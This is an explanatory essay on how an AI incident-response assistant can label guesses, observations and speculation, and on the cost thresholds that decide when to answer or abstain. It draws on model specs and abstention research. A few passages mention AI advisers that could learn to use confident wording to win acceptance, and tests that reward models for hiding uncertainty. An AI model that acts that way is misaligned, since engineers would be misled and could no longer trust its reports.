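Suppose a hotel-booking site's database accepts at most 500 connections at once. A connection is an open line between the site's software and the database, and about 120 are normally in use. At 03:40 an alarm goes off because all 500 are in use and new bookings are failing. The assistant can read the site's metrics and its record of releases and scheduled jobs, but it doesn't have permission to query the database.

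A polished reply might read:

> The booking database has run out of connections because the nightly clean-up job has locked the bookings table. The job started at 03:30, and connections climbed from 120 to the limit of 500 as requests queued behind it. Low processor use confirms that the queries are waiting rather than running. I recommend stopping the job to release the lock, then having it delete old bookings in smaller batches so that this doesn't happen again.

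This is easy to follow and may well be right, but it presents several kinds of claim in the same tone. The connection counts and the start time are measurements. The lock is an inference, since nobody has looked inside the database. "Confirms" is too strong, because processor use would be just as low if the connections were idle. The advice about smaller batches is speculation, because the assistant has never seen the job's code.

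The paragraph also omits two things the assistant knew. The same job had run on each of the previous 30 nights without trouble, and a new version of the booking software had gone live at 03:25. Here is the reply in labelled form:

> - Guess (unconfirmed, about 60%): The nightly clean-up job has locked the bookings table, and requests are queuing behind it.
> - Next check: Listing the database's connections and what each one is doing takes about a minute and changes nothing. If most are waiting for a lock that the job holds, the guess is right. If most are idle, the 03:25 release is the more likely cause. Any other result means neither explanation fits.
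> - Main alternative: The booking software released at 03:25 may not be closing its connections.
> - Observed: Connections rose from 120 to 500 between 03:31 and 03:40. The job started at 03:30. Processor use is 15%. The job ran without trouble on the last 30 nights.
> - Inferred: Because processor use is low, most connections are probably waiting or idle.
> - Speculation: The job may be deleting too many rows at once. I have not seen its code.

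### What each label does

The confidence figure helps the engineer decide how much to check before acting. At 60%, stopping the job without checking would be risky. On some databases it would also be slow, because when a large deletion is halted, the database has to undo the deletions already made.

The observations remain useful even if the guess is wrong. An engineer who rules out the clean-up job still knows when the connections began to rise and doesn't have to start again. This only works if the observations are real. An assistant that labels an inference "Observed" does more harm than one that uses no labels, so each observation should link to the graph or log entry it came from.

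Mistakes often occur in the inference. When Claude misread Palcuie's graph of the lost cache, the two lines on the graph were accurate, but Claude wrongly concluded that customers were sending more requests. A colleague who sees the inference on its own line can question it without doubting the data. Marking speculation separately has the more modest purpose of keeping the redesign of the clean-up job out of the conversation while bookings are failing.

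A rival explanation helps keep engineers from fixating on the assistant's main guess. It gives a second engineer something to pursue and shows what the assistant would suspect next. It also makes it possible to choose a useful check, one whose result would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

Suppose the assistant gives a 60% chance that the job is at fault, 30% that the release is, and 10% that it's something else. The odds of job to release are then 2 to 1. New evidence changes those odds in proportion to how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other. If idle connections are 20 times more likely when the release is at fault, finding them shifts the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the release. Checking whether bookings are still failing would leave the odds at 2 to 1, because failures are equally likely under both explanations.

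Stating in advance what each result would mean also makes it harder for a tired engineer to treat whatever comes back as confirmation.

A general disclaimer does none of this, because it doesn't help the engineer judge how likely the guess is to be right. Putting "this may be wrong" on every line is hardly better, because it attaches the same doubt to the connection count, which the engineer can easily confirm, as to the remark about batches, which has almost no evidence behind it. The engineer then has to distrust everything or learn to skip the warnings. Experiments are needed to find out whether engineers heed more specific labels.

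### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers give their models general instructions about expressing doubt, though not for outages in particular. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" in a list of default behaviours, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI (2025) kept this ranking in the October 2025 version. "Hedged" here covers any qualified answer, from a vague "may" to a full labelled guess.

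OpenAI's rule of thumb in that version is that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. OpenAI also wants more explicit warnings where errors have serious consequences, as they often do in production systems. But the phrases it suggests, such as "I think" and "It might be", are closer to hedges than to labelled guesses, and it tells models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. These are defaults, so a company setting up an operations assistant can ask for numbers and labels.

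Other passages of the 2025 Spec come closer to recommending a labelled guess. OpenAI usually wants the model to attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. In one example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen. In the approved reply, the model explains that it can't make out the label and asks for the name of the medication. An operations assistant might similarly ask for the list of connections.

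OpenAI also treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying. An assistant that left out the 03:25 release to make its explanation tidier would probably break this rule. OpenAI also wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so an engineer who asks, "It's the release, isn't it?" should still hear that the clean-up job is more likely.

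OpenAI has since changed the Spec. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October it reorganised the document around five values and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including truthfulness about what the model is uncertain of.

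In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The review's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a diagnosis that is only 60% likely while bookings are failing.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz notes that it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence, and discourages deliberate vagueness.

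Both companies want a model to sound confident when it has good reason to be, but they differ on how to judge a reasonable guess that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI ranks any hedged wrong answer below giving no answer. By a calibration standard, a wrong guess made with 60% confidence isn't a failure in itself, since about 40% of such guesses should be wrong. But an assistant can't use calibration alone to decide when a guess is worth giving.

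These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges in the current Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

### Why a ranking cannot settle when to abstain

OpenAI's ranking orders answers by how they turn out, but an assistant has to choose before it knows whether its guess is right. It also needs to know how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a hedged right answer saves g minutes compared with no answer, and a hedged wrong answer costs c minutes. If the guess has probability p of being right, giving it saves time on average only when

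p × g > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as p > c / (g + c).

If a right guess at the hotel site saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes five, the assistant should offer a guess whenever it is more than 20% sure. At a bank, a right guess might also save 20 minutes, but a wrong one could waste 60 because staff would have to reconcile interrupted payments, so the threshold rises to 75%. Both could fully accept OpenAI's ranking and still need opposite policies, because a guess at 60% confidence would save the hotel site ten minutes on average and lose the bank twelve.

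Now suppose the bank's engineers always spend a minute checking the guess before they act, and the check reliably exposes a wrong one. A right guess then saves 19 minutes and a wrong one wastes one, so the threshold falls from 75% to 5%. The same 60% guess now saves the bank 11 minutes on average. This is probably the best argument for the labelled guess, but it holds only if the engineers run the check and the check can catch the error. A guess hedged only with "may" would have the same place in OpenAI's ranking, but it would give the engineers no check to run.

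OpenAI's examples in the 2025 Spec don't follow the ranking strictly. In one example reply to a hard mathematics problem, the model tries two approaches and admits that it couldn't find the answer. In another, it gives a wrong answer, 337, but warns that it relied on an assumption it isn't sure of. The admission of failure is better according to the ranking, but OpenAI marks both replies as having "minor issues".

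### To-dos in incident reviews

Palcuie's team at Anthropic uses a simple form of labelling in its postmortems. Someone gives Claude the incident's chat channel, a transcript of the video call and a template. Claude drafts the review and inserts a to-do at any passage it isn't certain about, for a human to resolve.

The team needs this because the drafts read well even when they are wrong. Palcuie estimates that Claude produces about 80% of the story in readable, convincing form, but finds it "very jumpy" about root causes. It tends to settle on one cause. It also lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a team never tested the fallback for its secondary database.

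A to-do marks the particular passage that needs attention and gives a person the job of resolving it, unlike a disclaimer at the top of the page. The document can't become official while a to-do is open. This rule also protects later work. Palcuie has seen unvetted documents spread through a company and cause "a loss of truth", and finds Claude much better at summarising the collection for planning once people have vetted it.

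But Claude inserts a to-do only where it detects its own uncertainty. If it states a wrong cause with confidence, the passage gets no to-do and looks finished. Palcuie therefore asks colleagues not to share any draft until a person has reviewed it. People could also delete to-dos just to finish a document sooner. Palcuie gives no figures on how many errors the practice catches.

During an outage, a team can't hold back every uncertain statement until someone resolves it, but it could delay risky actions until someone has resolved the relevant uncertainty. At the hotel site, the assistant could post its guess immediately, but the tool that stops the clean-up job would stay locked until someone had listed the database's connections.

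### Objections to labelling

An engineer under pressure may not have time to read six labelled lines. The labelled reply about the booking database is more than twice as long as the polished one, and several such messages might arrive during the same incident. Chat users also seem to dislike unnecessary caveats. OpenAI reduced them, along with "overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback when it updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model in March 2026.

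The assistant doesn't have to show all the labels at once. For reports on side effects, OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommends putting the key points first and offering the detail on request, which would suit incidents too. The first message about the database could read, "It's probably the 03:30 clean-up job (60%), possibly the 03:25 release. Before stopping anything, list the database's connections. If they're waiting on the job's lock, it's the job. If they're idle, it's the release." This is less than half the length of the polished paragraph, and an engineer can open the remaining detail if the check gives a surprising result. When the evidence is decisive, the assistant can name the cause and link to the proof.

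A different problem is that the confidence figure may be falsely precise. "60%" looks like a measurement, but the assistant may have little basis for choosing it over 50% or 70%. A single team would struggle to tell from its own incidents whether the assistant's stated confidence is accurate. Even if its 60% guesses were right 60% of the time in the long run, the number right out of 40 could easily be between 18 and 30.

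This is a good reason to use a few broad bands, such as "likely", "about even" and "unlikely", and to define each as a range. Replacing the figure with an undefined "probably" would only hide the problem, because two readers could interpret the word differently and nobody could later score it. The exact figure matters less when the check is quick. An engineer should spend a minute listing the connections whether the guess is at 40% or 80%. The difference matters more when the only available check is burdensome, such as waking the developer who wrote the clean-up job.

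The most cynical objection is that labels protect the assistant's maker more than the reader. After an outage, the maker can point to the word "unconfirmed" and blame the engineer who acted on the answer. Meta's spokesperson did something similar by citing the footer that identified its agent as a bot. A maker worried about blame would have a strong incentive to mark every answer unconfirmed, including those the assistant had good evidence for.

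Labels are harder to abuse in this way when a check could prove the assistant wrong. Nobody can refute "AI can make mistakes", but if the guess about the clean-up job is wrong, a list of idle connections would show it within a minute. Makers could also publish how often their assistants' guesses at each level of confidence turned out to be right. A maker whose assistant marked everything as unconfirmed would then have to explain why so many of those answers were correct.

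Labelling a guess can also leave the engineer with work the assistant could have done. An assistant with permission to run a safe check should usually run it and report the result. At the hotel site, the engineers could give the assistant permission to list the database's connections, so that next time it could include the list in its first message.

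## When a wrong answer costs more than an incomplete one

The hotel site's 20% threshold and the bank's 75% threshold both follow from one rule. If a right answer saves B minutes of outage compared with no answer, and a wrong one costs C minutes, the assistant should answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject uncertain cases. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection, so the system should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to know the exact probability that it is right, because it would answer at either 88% or 96%. An assistant's confidence therefore has to be accurate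 near the threshold but can be rough elsewhere.

Examiners can use the same rule to discourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, give one point for a right answer and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. Putting B = 1 and C = t/(1 − t) into the rule gives

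C / (B + C) = [t / (1 − t)] / [1 / (1 − t)] = t

so the penalty sets the threshold at exactly t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and for 90% it is 9. For 75% it is 3, although Kalai and colleagues print 2. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, scale the points so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. An answer is then worth p − t, which makes the threshold easy to see.

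### Thresholds in minutes

Suppose a right answer saves 20 minutes (B). The threshold for guessing depends on how many minutes the engineer would lose by acting on a wrong answer (C), and on whether the assistant has a useful partial answer to give instead. If the partial answer is worth V minutes, the average value of a guess with probability p of being right, pB − (1 − p)C, must be above V rather than 0. This raises the threshold for p to (C + V) / (B + C).

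| A wrong answer leads to | C (minutes) | Threshold if the alternative is silence | Threshold if a partial answer is worth 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting change that is easy to reverse | 5 | 20% | 52% |
| A needless restart of a large database | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| Lost data | 1,000 | 98% | 99% |

A diagnosis can justify some recommendations and not others. An assistant that is 60% sure a release is at fault has enough evidence to suggest switching off a feature, but not to suggest restoring the database from last night's backup, which would discard today's orders.

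The partial answer makes the most difference when mistakes do little harm. The assistant might as well suggest a 25% guess about a harmless setting if it has nothing else to offer, but when it could give a partial answer instead, the guess has to be more likely right than wrong. If the established facts would save as much time as the diagnosis, V equals B and no uncertain guess is worth giving in their place.

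The rule also applies to the earlier comparison between two assistants that each faced 100 alarms. The bolder one gave 16 more right answers and 24 more wrong ones, so the cautious one is better if 24C is more than 16B. When B is 20 minutes, this is true if C is above about 13 minutes. If the cautious assistant also gives a partial answer worth eight minutes in each of the 40 cases it leaves open, it saves another 320 minutes. The bolder assistant's 16 extra right answers save the same amount, so the cautious one is then better if wrong answers waste any time.

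### What the reader catches

So far the engineer has acted on whatever the assistant wrote. Suppose instead that the engineer spends k minutes checking each guess and catches a share d of the wrong ones. Showing the guess is then worth

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)C − k

A right guess still saves B, a wrong one does harm only if the engineer misses it, and the check takes time either way.

For example, a guess might be 60% likely to be right, with B at 20 minutes, C at 120 minutes and a check that takes three minutes. If engineers catch 30% of wrong guesses, showing the guess loses 24.6 minutes on average (12 − 33.6 − 3). If they catch 90%, it saves 4.2 minutes (12 − 4.8 − 3). Showing the guess breaks even when engineers catch about 81% of wrong guesses.

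Weak human review barely lowers how sure the assistant should be before it answers. With no review, it would need to be 86% sure. That threshold falls only to 84% if engineers catch 30% of errors, but to 47% if they catch 90%. A company that justifies bold guesses by citing human review should therefore know roughly what share of errors its reviewers catch.

These figures assume that the alternative to the guess is no answer. If the alternative is a partial answer worth eight minutes, the same guess needs a catch rate of about 98%. But a good labelled guess also lists the observations, so an engineer who rejects the guess still has facts worth eight minutes. That lowers the required rate to about 92%.

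The formula assumes that checking never discards a right answer, but people do sometimes reject correct AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, hotel reviews and news headlines with AI advice. When the AI was right but contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. These disagreements made up 21% of all cases, and the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so people rejected roughly 18% of its right answers. If engineers rejected right answers at the same rate, the 4.2-minute gain would shrink to about two minutes, and the break-even catch rate would rise to 86%. The real loss could be larger, because an engineer who has ruled out the true cause may not return to it for a while.

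The catch rate also depends on the answer. An engineer who believes the stated confidence should check only if the expected saving, (1 − p)dC, exceeds k. When C is 120 minutes, d is 90% and k is three minutes, checking is worthwhile only below about 97% confidence. An assistant that claims 99% confidence when it is right 60% of the time therefore gives a sensible engineer a reason to skip the check. An engineer who acts on that guess without checking loses 36 minutes on average.

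*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which a person receives AI advice and then chooses how much more information to gather before acting. In this model, even well-calibrated advice can lower the average quality of decisions by changing what the person gathers.

For example, suppose an engineer is already 96% sure of a cause, and a three-minute check takes only the engineer's own effort. Checking is worthwhile, and the resulting decision saves 18.7 minutes of outage on average. Now suppose the assistant's report makes the engineer 98% sure three times out of four and 90% sure otherwise. At 98%, the engineer reasonably skips the check, so the decision now saves only 17.1 minutes on average. The effort saved is worth more than the lost 1.6 minutes, but customers have a slightly longer outage.

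For this reason a team would ideally measure whether people decide better with the guess than without it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of a piece of information as

r₀ − r₁

where r₀ is a person's expected loss when deciding without the information and r₁ is the expected loss with it. They prove that the best policy shows the information only when this value clears a threshold, which is never below zero and rises if the system can show information only in a limited share of cases. On their benchmark datasets, showing information selectively worked better than either always or never showing it.

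Giacchetta and colleagues gave each case to at least two people, one with the information and one without, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both ways. An operations team could replay old incidents with one engineer seeing the assistant's guess and another seeing only the telemetry. The resulting estimates of the guess's effect would be rough, and Giacchetta and colleagues show that a policy based on bad estimates can do worse than never showing the information, although only by a limited amount.

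### When to run one more query

An assistant can often gather more evidence before choosing between a guess and an incomplete answer. Another query is worth running if its result could change the answer and the expected improvement outweighs the harm from the delay.

In the earlier unchecked case, B is 20, C is 40 and a partial answer is worth eight minutes. If the assistant is 60% sure of its guess, naming the cause now would lose four minutes on average, so the partial answer is better. But if a query could show for certain whether the guess is right, there is a 60% chance that it would confirm the guess, which is then worth 20 minutes, and a 40% chance that it would refute the guess and leave the partial answer, worth eight. The average is 15.2 minutes, which is 7.2 more than the partial answer alone, so the query is worth running if it takes less than 7.2 minutes.

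Most queries are less decisive. Suppose the expected error message appears in 90% of cases where the guess is right and in 20% where it is wrong. Finding the message raises the probability that the guess is right from 60% to 87%, above the 80% threshold, so the assistant would name the cause. If the message is missing, the assistant gives the partial answer. The average value is now 10.6 minutes, so the query is worth at most 2.6 minutes of delay.

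If the message appeared in 60% of cases where the guess was right and 50% of cases where it was wrong, finding it would raise the probability that the guess was right to only 64%. The assistant would give the partial answer whether or not it found the message, so the query would waste time.

An assistant that looks only one query ahead can give up too soon, though. For example, two independent pieces of evidence might each be twice as likely if the guess is right as if it's wrong. Either one alone raises confidence in the guess from 60% to 75%, which isn't enough, but both together raise it to 86%. Queries that wouldn't be enough individually can still be worth running if the assistant could realistically reach the threshold by combining them.

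Delay does little harm if the assistant posts its partial answer immediately and then keeps investigating, because the engineers have something to work with in the meantime. The main downsides are then the computing time, the demands on the engineers' attention and any extra load on a system that is already struggling. That load can be serious if the query scans a large table in an overloaded database.

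### How much outages cost

A team might try to fill in the formula with published figures on what outages cost. Recent surveys give very different answers:

- Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) asked data-centre operators about their most damaging recent outage. It cost less than $100,000 in 29% of cases, between $100,000 and $1 million in 52%, and more than $1 million in 19%. Only 77 people answered the question.
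- Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) puts the average at $15,000 a minute for the world's 2,000 largest companies, or $600 billion a year in total. The research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 executives to produce these estimates.
- New Relic (2025) reports a median of $2 million an hour for high-impact outages, or about $33,000 a minute, from a survey of more than 1,700 engineers and IT leaders.

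Splunk and New Relic both sell software for monitoring systems, so they benefit if outages look expensive. The figures also measure different things. Power failures were the main cause of the data-centre outages, at 56%, while Splunk counts slow service as downtime. Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) says the survey covered downtime triggered by cybersecurity incidents, but Splunk classes only 32% of the incidents that way. Costs vary by industry. New Relic's *$1.8 Million Per Hour* gives that figure for high-impact outages at financial companies, while New Relic's survey of 147 people in retail found a median of $1 million.

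An average cost per minute is also a poor guide to how much a company would save by ending an outage one minute sooner. About a third of the direct costs in Splunk's breakdown are regulatory fines, ransoms and other extortion payments. Ending an outage 20 minutes earlier would not by itself save a company $300,000.

You can often apply the rule without a dollar figure. If a right answer shortens an outage and a wrong one lengthens it, the cost per minute appears in both B and C and cancels out. An online shop and a stock exchange with the same B and C in minutes should use the same threshold, even if the exchange loses a thousand times more money per minute.

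The dollar cost of an outage matters when a mistake does harm other than prolonging the outage. Suppose a wrong instruction would destroy data worth $15 million. If the outage costs $15,000 a minute, that loss equals 1,000 minutes of outage, and the threshold is 98%. At a company that loses $1,000 a minute, the same loss equals 15,000 minutes, and the threshold is 99.9%. It therefore makes sense to accept more risk of a fixed loss to end an outage sooner when the outage is more expensive.

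### Rare disasters and unknown costs

C is an average, and a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 99% of wrong answers waste ten minutes each, but 1% lead someone to wipe a database, which does damage equivalent to 10,000 wasted minutes. The average is about 110 minutes, which makes the threshold 85%. A team that considered only the typical mistake would set it at 33%. The team's records might not reveal the problem, because after 50 wrong answers there would still be a 60% chance that the disaster had never happened.

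Very large losses do occur, though the published examples were not caused by AI advice. Uptime Institute lists a 2025 battery fire at a South Korean government facility that permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data, and a mainframe software failure at Barclays that disrupted banking for days. An average also counts one loss of 10,000 minutes the same as 1,000 losses of ten minutes, which is wrong for a company that could survive the small losses but not the large one. For actions that could destroy data, a hard limit on what the assistant and the engineer can do is safer than a 98% threshold, because nobody can tell whether an assistant is 98% or 95% accurate from a modest number of incidents.

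The harm from ordinary mistakes is also uncertain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that methods for weighing errors rely on knowing how harmful each kind of error is, which is usually unknown. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base test penalties on real harm, because harm depends on the application and its users. An operations team has an easier task, since it knows its own application and can estimate how long each kind of mistake would take to undo.

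Its estimates needn't be precise, because doubling C never raises the threshold by more than about 17 percentage points. If the threshold could be either 67% or 80%, the difference matters for a guess at 70%, but not for one at 30% or 95%.

Errors in p can do more damage. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and suggests using different thresholds for different classes of answer. For example, a team that had seen Claude repeatedly and wrongly blame a lack of capacity could require more confidence for that diagnosis than for others.

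A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another. Terven and colleagues trained a selector to predict whether a language model's answers to trivia questions were right. It improved results on the dataset it was trained for, but on a second set it scored below a system that always abstained. An assistant tuned on last year's incidents could fail the same way after the company rebuilds its network.

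### Effects on later incidents

The formula treats each incident separately, but an answer given today can affect how well engineers handle the next incident. Palcuie worries that engineers who only approve Claude's fixes will become worse at spotting its mistakes. If a year of this lowered the catch rate in the earlier example from 90% to 70%, showing the guess would go from saving 4.2 minutes to losing 5.4. A team that looked only at the time saved on right answers would miss the decline. The team could test for it by occasionally having engineers diagnose an old incident without help.

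Abstaining also has long-term effects. *When not to help* (2025) presents a mathematical model of repeated advice from an AI that is assumed to be always right. Users follow the advice when they are paying attention and otherwise decide alone, so even correct advice doesn't help a user who ignores it. If engineers opened only half of an assistant's reports because most contained no diagnosis, they would lose about half of its benefit, including some confident diagnoses.

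This might justify a somewhat lower threshold for offering suggestions that are quick to try and easy to undo, but wrong answers can also drive readers away. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that decides whether to speak by considering how likely a particular person is to accept its advice and the burden its advice would impose. Such a system would have to avoid learning to use confident wording to get its advice accepted. A safer way to keep engineers reading is to make partial answers useful, so that a report without a diagnosis still saves them a few minutes.

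## How well language models recognise their own guesses

The rule for when to answer depends on p, the probability that the answer is right. A team can estimate in advance how many minutes a wrong answer would waste, but during an incident the model, or a program that checks its answers, has to estimate p. If neither can distinguish a guess from a well-supported answer, the assistant will give wrong answers even if the team chooses the threshold carefully.

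### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, like the "about 60%" in the labelled guess about the hotel site's database. This works with any model, but the percentage is itself generated text. Such figures were often too high in earlier experiments reviewed by Terven and colleagues.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model calculates a score for every token it might write next. A program can show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the scores for "True" and "False" directly. If z is the first score minus the second, the estimate is

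P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for "True" gives 88%. Teams can use this method only if the model's provider reveals the scores.

A program can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Each reply looks confident by itself, but the disagreement shows that the model was guessing. For longer answers, the program first has to group replies that mean the same thing in different words.

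Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree doesn't catch a mistake it makes every time. Claude told Palcuie that the lost cache was a capacity problem whenever it saw the graph, so asking it five more times would probably have produced the same wrong answer.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. TruthRL, one such method, gives different rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The resulting model may never state its confidence as a percentage, so users can judge that confidence only by whether it answers.

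### Calibration and sorting

Confidence figures can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant diagnoses 100 incidents, gets 70 right, and attaches 70% confidence to every diagnosis. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the engineer can't use it to work out which 30 diagnoses are wrong.

Assistant B states 95% confidence in 60 of its diagnoses, of which 54 are right, and 85% in the other 40, of which 16 are right. B is badly calibrated, since it is right 90% of the time when it states 95% and 40% of the time when it states 85%, but it is much better than Assistant A at sorting right answers from wrong ones. ROC AUC, the usual measure of sorting, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A scores 50%, the same as chance, and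 B scores 79%.

B's problem is easy to fix if the team has a record of which past diagnoses were right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 75%. With B's original figures, all 100 diagnoses pass, and the result is 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. If the team replaces 95% with 90% and 85% with 40%, only the first 60 pass, and the result is 54 − 3 × 6 = 36. This kind of correction can't help A, because the threshold will always pass either all of its diagnoses or none.

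Researchers often make this correction by replacing z in the formula for P(True) with αz + β and choosing α and β to fit a set of graded answers. As long as α is positive, this changes the percentages but not their order, so a model that is bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones still needs better evidence or a better way of judging its answers.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

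Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers have been rewarding models for hiding uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets four right, so it scores 64 points to the first model's 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers. A developer who picks models by their test scores would choose the second.

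Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They prove that a model can generate falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The proof uses the model as a fact-checker. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and accept a statement if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. A model that seldom generated falsehoods, and whose probabilities matched the training text overall, would make a good checker. So if true and false statements are too alike for the checker to separate, the model must generate falsehoods. Leaving out two correction terms that are usually small, the result is

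share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × the checker's error rate

Birthdays are an example, because they follow no pattern and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A company's timeout settings are probably similar, since they also follow little pattern and may appear in only one internal document.

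A finished assistant can still avoid wrong answers, because a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but tests that mark answers only as right or wrong discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the best-known tests to penalise errors, and think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not be enough.

The proposed penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t. A newer version gives t points for abstaining, one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. This is the same rule on a different scale, because subtracting t from each score and dividing the result by 1 − t gives the original points.

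### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The penalty discourages guessing only if the model takes it into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using 12 versions taken from successive stages of their training. The models answered 1,000 short factual questions, with prompts that stated the threshold and the points for abstaining.

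At a threshold of 75%, all 12 models scored worse than a system that always abstains. They were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when Moon made them answer everything. But a model with low accuracy can still avoid a negative score by abstaining more.

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". This raised the average abstention rate from 20% of questions to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the offer of an abstention and hardly at all to the threshold.

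Without the extra line, the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence in the answer stayed the same. In the worst case, 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent in this way.

The models might have had no usable sense of their own confidence, so Moon tried supplying it. For example, Moon might tell a model that a candidate answer was 80% likely to be right, then ask whether to give it. The model should answer if the threshold for answering is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

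Larger models are probably better at recognising their own guesses. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

A team that tells its assistant to name a cause only when it is 80% sure should test whether the number has any effect. It could replay the same incidents with thresholds of 50% and 95% and compare how often the assistant names a cause. If the rates are about the same, the assistant isn't applying the threshold, though the instruction may still be making it more cautious in general.

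Moon instead has an ordinary program apply the threshold. The program corrects the model's P(True) score using graded answers and shows an answer only if the corrected score exceeds the threshold, so raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method beat the prompt with the extra line. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and used it on another, the method did worse than that prompt at a threshold of 75%.

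### Doubt inside the model

A model may show signs of doubt internally and still give an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such signs in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each containing some the models couldn't properly answer. One set included questions with no definite answer, and another included passages that lacked the requested information. The third required facts from several documents, one of which was sometimes missing. This third set is probably the closest to an incident with a gap in the telemetry.

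Nguyen and colleagues examined each model just before it wrote its first token. They took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". Predicting that the model would answer if the difference was positive, and abstain otherwise, was correct 97.6% of the time.

The difference also helped separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an average ROC AUC of 81%. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. On those, the models leaned less strongly towards answering than they usually did on answerable questions, but they still answered.

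To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of a model's attention heads, which move information between words, and to the layers that process this information. They tuned all the gates together so that the model would answer and abstain when it should. Then they applied pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close them. Gates on irrelevant parts followed the pressure. A gate that stayed open under pressure to close belonged to a part that promotes answering, and one that stayed closed under pressure to open belonged to a part that promotes abstention.

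Typically only about 5% of the parts mattered. Those that promote answering tend to act early, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstention parts a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers.

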